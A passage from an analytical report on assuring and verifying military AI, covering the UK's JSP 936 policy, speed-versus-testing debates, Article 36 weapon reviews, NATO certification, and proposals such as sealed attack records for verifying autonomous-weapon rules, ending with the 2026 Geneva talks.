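JSP 936 is the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on AI and includes the rules on traceability and data described earlier. The ministry calls Part 1 its principal policy framework for adopting AI. The current public edition is version 1.1, dated 13 November 2024. The policy is internal and does not have the force of law, but its "musts" bind the ministry's staff, and they bind companies through their contracts. The Military Aviation Authority's notice on learned components in aircraft and the ministry's handbook for AI practitioners are mostly advice. However,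 the law firm Burges Salmon tells suppliers that the handbook gives an important indication of how the ministry expects them to provide evidence.

The UK Ministry of Defence did not expect full compliance with *JSP 936 Part 1* straight away. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. This makes an auditor's job harder, because a team with no record of its data's provenance may have broken a mandatory requirement or may be waiting for a tool.

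On paper, the UK Ministry of Defence assigns responsibility more clearly than the Pentagon does. Each of the ministry's main organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and yearly assurance statements are meant to show how well the organisation follows the directive. *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025), published by the ministry, describes progress from these officers' point of view. An auditor therefore has a named person to question, but the people responsible for compliance are also the ones reporting on it. That is a weaker check than GAO's survey, despite the survey's faults. An outside auditor could test a yearly statement by choosing one system it covers and asking for that system's development record that same week.

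In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements and grouped the practical obstacles under eight headings. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automatically written summary, these include evidence management, the adequacy of the evidence and argument, human–AI interaction and ethics.

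The drone example shows why these requirements are hard to meet. The directive doesn't specify how much evidence a contractor needs, and every retraining adds test results that somebody must match to the right version. Human oversight is hard to demonstrate for the 20 seconds when no human has a link to the drone.

Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a sound foundation but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to support it. Because they studied the directive's text rather than a sample of programmes, their eight headings show where teams are likely to struggle but not how many do.

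Britain's Ministry of Defence has detailed controls for AI, but CSIS finds that it has no separate pathway for buying software or AI, so programmes are run on assumptions made for hardware. The Pentagon does have a pathway for software, though it lacks some controls for AI.

### The case for speed

Hegseth has argued that checks like these can slow development too much. In a January speech quoted by NPR, he called military AI a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (systems that don't behave quite as intended). He also said it was unacceptable for staff work and committees to take months or years.

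People who share this view would argue, roughly, that armies should field systems early and repair them as they go. They would say that soldiers die while better equipment waits for approval, that committees cause much of the delay, and that a rival that fields the equipment first gains an advantage. They would add that the usual way of buying weapons, with one large delivery at the end, doesn't suit software, and that an imperfect system will improve in the field because real use reveals faults that no test range would.

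Delay does lead to deaths, and the war in Ukraine makes this more pressing, but some checks cause far more delay than others. A force that makes 1,000 attacks a week makes one every ten minutes on average, so the picture comparison that exposed version 11D would delay one attack at most, while four weeks of range flights would delay 4,000. With the decoys in the earlier example, that four-week delay would waste about 500 drones.

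Mistakes also kill people and weaken the army that makes them. The Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the three people aboard, and an army whose drones hit ambulances may lose the support of its allies.

A race between great powers is a weaker reason to shorten testing than a war. Ukrainian units lose people every week that a fix is late, whereas a race lasting years leaves time for weeks of testing if somebody plans it early. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports near-term deadlines for guidance, careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. Ten months is also long enough to build a shared set of hidden test pictures, and the command would need one for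 every drone it buys.

Hegseth has a point about committees, and a meeting that adds a signature but no evidence should be cut. But GAO reports that the responsible-AI council stopped meeting for months, and officials in four components said they ran into problems during that time that collaboration would have helped with. Air Force officials, for instance, had trouble getting other components' practices while setting up their own oversight. A useful committee can save people from solving the same problem separately. Cutting reviewers may also lengthen the wait unless the number of reviews falls too.

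The complaint about single deliveries is right too, but software that changes often needs frequent testing. Manual 5000.101 already requires testing to keep pace with the model's development, so the binding rule is consistent with the argument for speed on this point.

Systems can improve in use, as the Ukrainian sound detector Zvook did when its makers retrained it on recordings of new weapons. Improvement depends on finding out what went wrong, which is difficult when an attack drone destroys its own memory as it strikes and nobody may report the van it hit. If three officials out of ten don't know whether anyone will monitor a system's outputs, those three projects can't count on learning from use. People who want to field a system early and repair it later have even more reason to insist on monitoring than those who are more cautious. They also need to check that each repair improves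 the system, since version 11D fixed the problem with decoys but made the drone worse at recognising ambulances.

Supporters of testing often reply that early tests save time overall. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI partly to uncertainty about testing and requirements, and says clear, consistent requirements would do the most to speed it up. That is plausible, because a company that knows what evidence it must produce can collect it from the first day, but it doesn't show that every early test saves more time than it takes.

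Suppose a check takes c days, has a probability q of finding a serious fault, and would spare the programme L days of repairs if it did. On average it saves time when

qL > c

If withdrawing and retraining a fielded model takes 30 days, a two-day check is worth doing when it has more than a one-in-15 chance of finding a fault that would otherwise force the withdrawal.

The drone's data set B shows how easily people can choose the wrong check. The programme manager waived the second labeller to meet the delivery date, but a second labeller following the same faulty rules would probably have agreed with the first and missed the fault. Checking some netted pictures against the range's list of vehicles would have exposed it in an afternoon, before the company trained version 9.

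## Legal weapon reviews and verification between states

The drone's army also has to decide whether the weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel have not, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on them. The Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

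The Protocol sets no procedure for legal weapon reviews. A state can assign the review to one military lawyer or to a committee that includes engineers and doctors, and it doesn't have to publish the result.

### What the reviewer has to decide

The reviewer first looks for a specific ban on the weapon, like the ones on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. She then asks whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, or severe and lasting damage to the environment. A small drone with an ordinary explosive charge raises no special problem here. It is harder to judge whether the weapon is indiscriminate, meaning that forces can't direct it at a particular military target or can't keep its effects within legal limits.

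With most weapons, the person who fires makes the legal judgments, so a rifle is still a lawful weapon even if a soldier murders a farmer with it. When the drone's link fails, its recogniser determines which vehicle it follows, which replaces part of the soldier's judgment. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether a commander who uses the drone as intended could still obey the rules on attacks. He may attack only military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain, and must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can call off the drone in its last 20 seconds. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and it may be in the air for more than a minute, but unlike the drone it can't switch to a different vehicle.

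A lawyer needs test results to answer these questions, because a description of the drone isn't enough. The usual accuracy score isn't among the most useful results.

| Legal question | Evidence about the drone |
|---|---|
| Can the pilot direct it at one vehicle? | How often it switches vehicles in full encounters with the link cut |
| Does it endanger protected vehicles? | Separate results for ambulances and other civilian vehicles |
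| Where would its use be lawful? | The operating domain, and how often civilians pass close to targets there |
| Can anyone stop a mistaken attack? | Flight time without a link, and tests of the conventional monitors |
| Will the commander know its limits? | The pilots' version of the list of weaknesses, and trials with pilots |

The law sets no acceptable error rate, so the reviewer must judge what rate is acceptable. The drone's limit of one wrong strike in 1,000 attacks assumes farmland where civilian vehicles seldom pass close to the target. Beside a busy road, where a civilian vehicle passes close to the target in half of attacks, the drone could strike a wrong vehicle once in 100 attacks with the same recogniser. The words "some or all circumstances" allow the reviewer to approve the drone for the farmland and forbid it near the road.

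Lawyers generally read the review duty as also covering significant changes to an existing weapon. With a learned component, significant changes are hard to identify. Version 11D had the same purpose, camera and warhead as version 10D, but was much worse at recognising ambulances. A reviewer can't repeat the review every week, but she can list in advance the results that would require a new one, such as any drop in ambulance recognition, and let other retraining go ahead. If the model learns in use, its behaviour isn't fixed, so she can assess only the limits placed on it.

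### Whether to ban unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, thinks national reviews are not enough. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target and the area and duration of use, along with human supervision. In August 2026, it published a working paper on the elements of a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026). Its president, Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

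The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The drone does not meet this definition as long as it attacks the vehicle the pilot marked, but a version that searched for tanks itself would. Whether that version would be banned depends on what "unpredictable" means. Nobody can predict a network's output for every new image, so a strict reading would ban every weapon that relies on a learned recogniser to choose targets. On a looser reading, a weapon is predictable if testers have measured how often it fails in the conditions where the army will use it. The looser reading is more workable, and it would still make the summer-trained drone unlawful in snow until somebody had tested it there.

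Some governments prefer to rely on existing law. The United States largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Britain has argued that existing law already covers these weapons. This position has merit because the rules on attacks apply whatever the technology, and a national reviewer can examine classified test results that no foreign inspector would see. But the reviewer works for the government that wants the weapon, and two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same error rate. Other states usually can't tell whether the reviewer had the test results, or whether a review took place.

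### Sharing evidence with allies

Allies have less reason to deceive each other, so a common certification standard should be possible. NATO began work on one on 7 February 2023 and meant to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The standard was to include quality controls and put NATO's six principles for AI into a form companies could follow. The principles include lawfulness, reliability, and "explainability and traceability".

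The standard still seems to be unfinished. Nguyen's May 2024 headquarters presentation, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, lists NATO's milestones in new technology but doesn't mention the standard. McDermid, discussing NATO's plans for its 2026 group of start-ups, says NATO is still developing the certification framework. NATO has written that its own bodies must comply with the standard "once issued", but member states may choose whether to use the related toolkits, so even a finished standard might not bind the army that buys the drone.

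Britain can ask for evidence without waiting for NATO, because JSP 936 requires an assurance statement for foreign AI. The statement is more useful if Britain can test part of it. Suppose an ally reports that its recogniser rarely misidentifies ambulances, but tested it only on white ones. Most British ambulances are yellow. Britain could send its own pictures and have the ally run the recogniser on them while a British officer watches. The ally would not have to reveal the weights or the training data.

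An ally's legal review is harder to reuse. Britain has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions and the United States has not, so a weapon can pass an American review and fail a British one.

### What inspectors can count

In arms control, verification means checking that a state keeps its commitments, since rivals have to assume that the other side may cheat. It doesn't have to catch every violation. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) cites the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit.

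Nuclear inspectors can often meet that standard because they have something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their different warheads. Inspectors can also count sites and visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, reports that the START I nuclear treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and that states have declared 97 chemical weapons plants for inspection.

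Counting works best at sites inspectors know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that an international system built around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although other states discovered these weapons programmes, or the governments running them gave them up, before they produced a bomb. Counting also requires political will. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

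Inspectors could count armed drones as well. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to check. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and the rule that most governments now discuss concerns who chooses the target. In the drone's software, the difference could be a single line:

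`target := pilot_mark`

`target := best_tank`

The first line makes the drone attack the vehicle the pilot marked, while the second makes it attack whichever vehicle the recogniser scores most highly as a tank. The airframe, camera, computer and network are the same in both cases. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and think armies would find the attempt far too intrusive.

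### Inspecting part of the software

Mittelsteadt proposes making inspections less intrusive by limiting what inspectors examine. He divides a weapon into "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume may contain AI, and "verification zones", which they may read. The part that releases the weapon goes in a verification zone. Every command to it passes through a checkpoint, a short piece of software that accepts a "fire" command only from a human source. The inspector has to understand the checkpoint but not the neural network behind it.

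This could work for a large drone that carries missiles, because a checkpoint can let a network send coordinates but block its order to fire. A small attack drone is itself the missile, so whatever steers it also chooses what it hits. A checkpoint could prove that the warhead stays safe until a pilot arms it, but the network can still guide the drone to a different vehicle after that.

Mittelsteadt also proposes looking for AI chips, which reveals fewer secrets than reading code. He accepts that a small drone may run its network on an ordinary processor. Even if inspectors find a chip in this drone, they can't tell which rule the drone follows, because a recogniser that helps the pilot needs the same chip as one that replaces him.

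A clean inspection also doesn't stay valid for long, because the owner can load new software as soon as the inspector leaves. Mittelsteadt suggests recording a hash of the approved code and comparing it at the next visit. That would catch a permanent change but not one that the owner reverses before then. If the hash covered the whole drone, every legitimate retraining would also look like a violation. It would be better to hash only the checkpoint, which rarely needs to change, and to have inspectors read the memory directly, since altered software could report the old hash. His other idea is to attach a sensor that detects the faint radiation a computer gives off and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. He presents all of these as ideas for engineers to develop.

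### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann avoid the question of what a drone could do and check what it did. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, updates their scheme, which works as follows:

1. The control station records the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
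2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of this record with the time. The state keeps the record itself.
3. The control station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs the moment of firing.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link.
5. Months later, it picks some attacks at random, or because something looks suspicious, and asks for the full records. It hashes them again and compares the results.

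The human command must come before the weapon fires, and the hash stored on the weapon shows that the weapon and its operator were in contact. A state can't rewrite a record after it learns which attack the inspectors have chosen. A challenge might be prompted by signs such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than operators could plausibly control.

The scheme reveals little, because a hash is useless to an enemy and the records are released only after a delay. Their release may do the military even less harm than the scheme's inventors expected, because an army that retrains its recogniser every week will have replaced the version in a six-month-old video many times.

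However, the scheme works badly for the attack drone. Altmann suggests that a weapon that destroys itself should send its data to the control station before the attack. Suppose the pilot marks a tank at 14:03:00, jamming cuts the link five seconds later, and the drone explodes at 14:03:25. The sealed record proves that a person chose a tank, but it would look the same if the drone hit a van. A state that wanted its drones to choose new targets after losing the link could use ordinary jamming to conceal this.

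A state could also leave attacks out. Suppose one attack in 100 is fully autonomous and goes unrecorded. Inspectors who draw their sample from the state's own log will never find one. They need an independent list, compiled from wreckage, witnesses and online video, which Altmann also recommends using. If they choose 300 attacks at random from such a list and demand the record of each, the chance of picking at least one unrecorded attack is

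1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Even then, the state may deny that the drone was its own, or blame a broken recorder. Faking a record is harder, because the state would have to produce the false video before the glass box stored the hash. But a glass box hashes whatever it receives, and computer-generated video has become far more convincing since 2013. Altmann lists cheating and self-destructing weapons among the problems that still need study.

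Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence together to make cheating not worth the risk. That is plausible for large weapons, whose long test programmes are hard to hide, but much less so for small drones. An army can openly test a recogniser that guides a drone over the last 500 metres, and the same tests would prepare the army to use a version that picks its own targets. By Nitze's standard, the scheme might expose autonomous attacks on a large scale, but it can't stop a state from preparing thousands of drones and then, on the first day of a war, changing the line of code that keeps them from picking their own targets.

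### Newer proposals and the cost of openness

The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would gather almost all AI chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors could count them. The largest models need many thousands of these chips, but a vehicle recogniser needs so few that the treaty would hardly affect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but names lack of political will and the loss of secrecy as the likely barriers. Inspectors at a drone factory could count airframes but would still face the problem of the single line. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, conclude that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement. They add that methods for reading a network's internal workings don't yet give evidence that all experts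 would accept.

Better inspection can also make a weapon easier to defeat. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite earlier research on this trade-off, in which the openness that proves compliance may also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit, as a copy of the recogniser's weights would. An article in War on the Rocks argues that these problems make each other worse in AI. Each extra assurance may expose something valuable, and hiding it leaves doubts that opponents of a treaty can use to demand still more assurance. The problem is less severe for sealed records than for software inspection, which is the best reason to keep developing them despite their gaps.

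### The talks in Geneva

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In October 2026, a group of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft treaty. Russia, the United States and Israel were among the states that opposed a timetable. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the pro-treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives the count of supporters halfway through the November review conference.

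The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November. By that evening, negotiators were already considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text at about two the next morning still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold favours a treaty, but Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises The Guardian, reports the same outcome, with states due to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026)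 reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

At the end of 2026 there is therefore no treaty on autonomous weapons for inspectors to verify, and no organisation to collect the hashes. States that want a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions, but the largest military powers stayed out of both treaties. Altmann suggests that armies could start keeping sealed records voluntarily and leave the hashes with an intermediary that both sides trust. If another state later accused an army of letting a drone choose its own target, the army could open the record of that attack, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had changed it since it was sealed.
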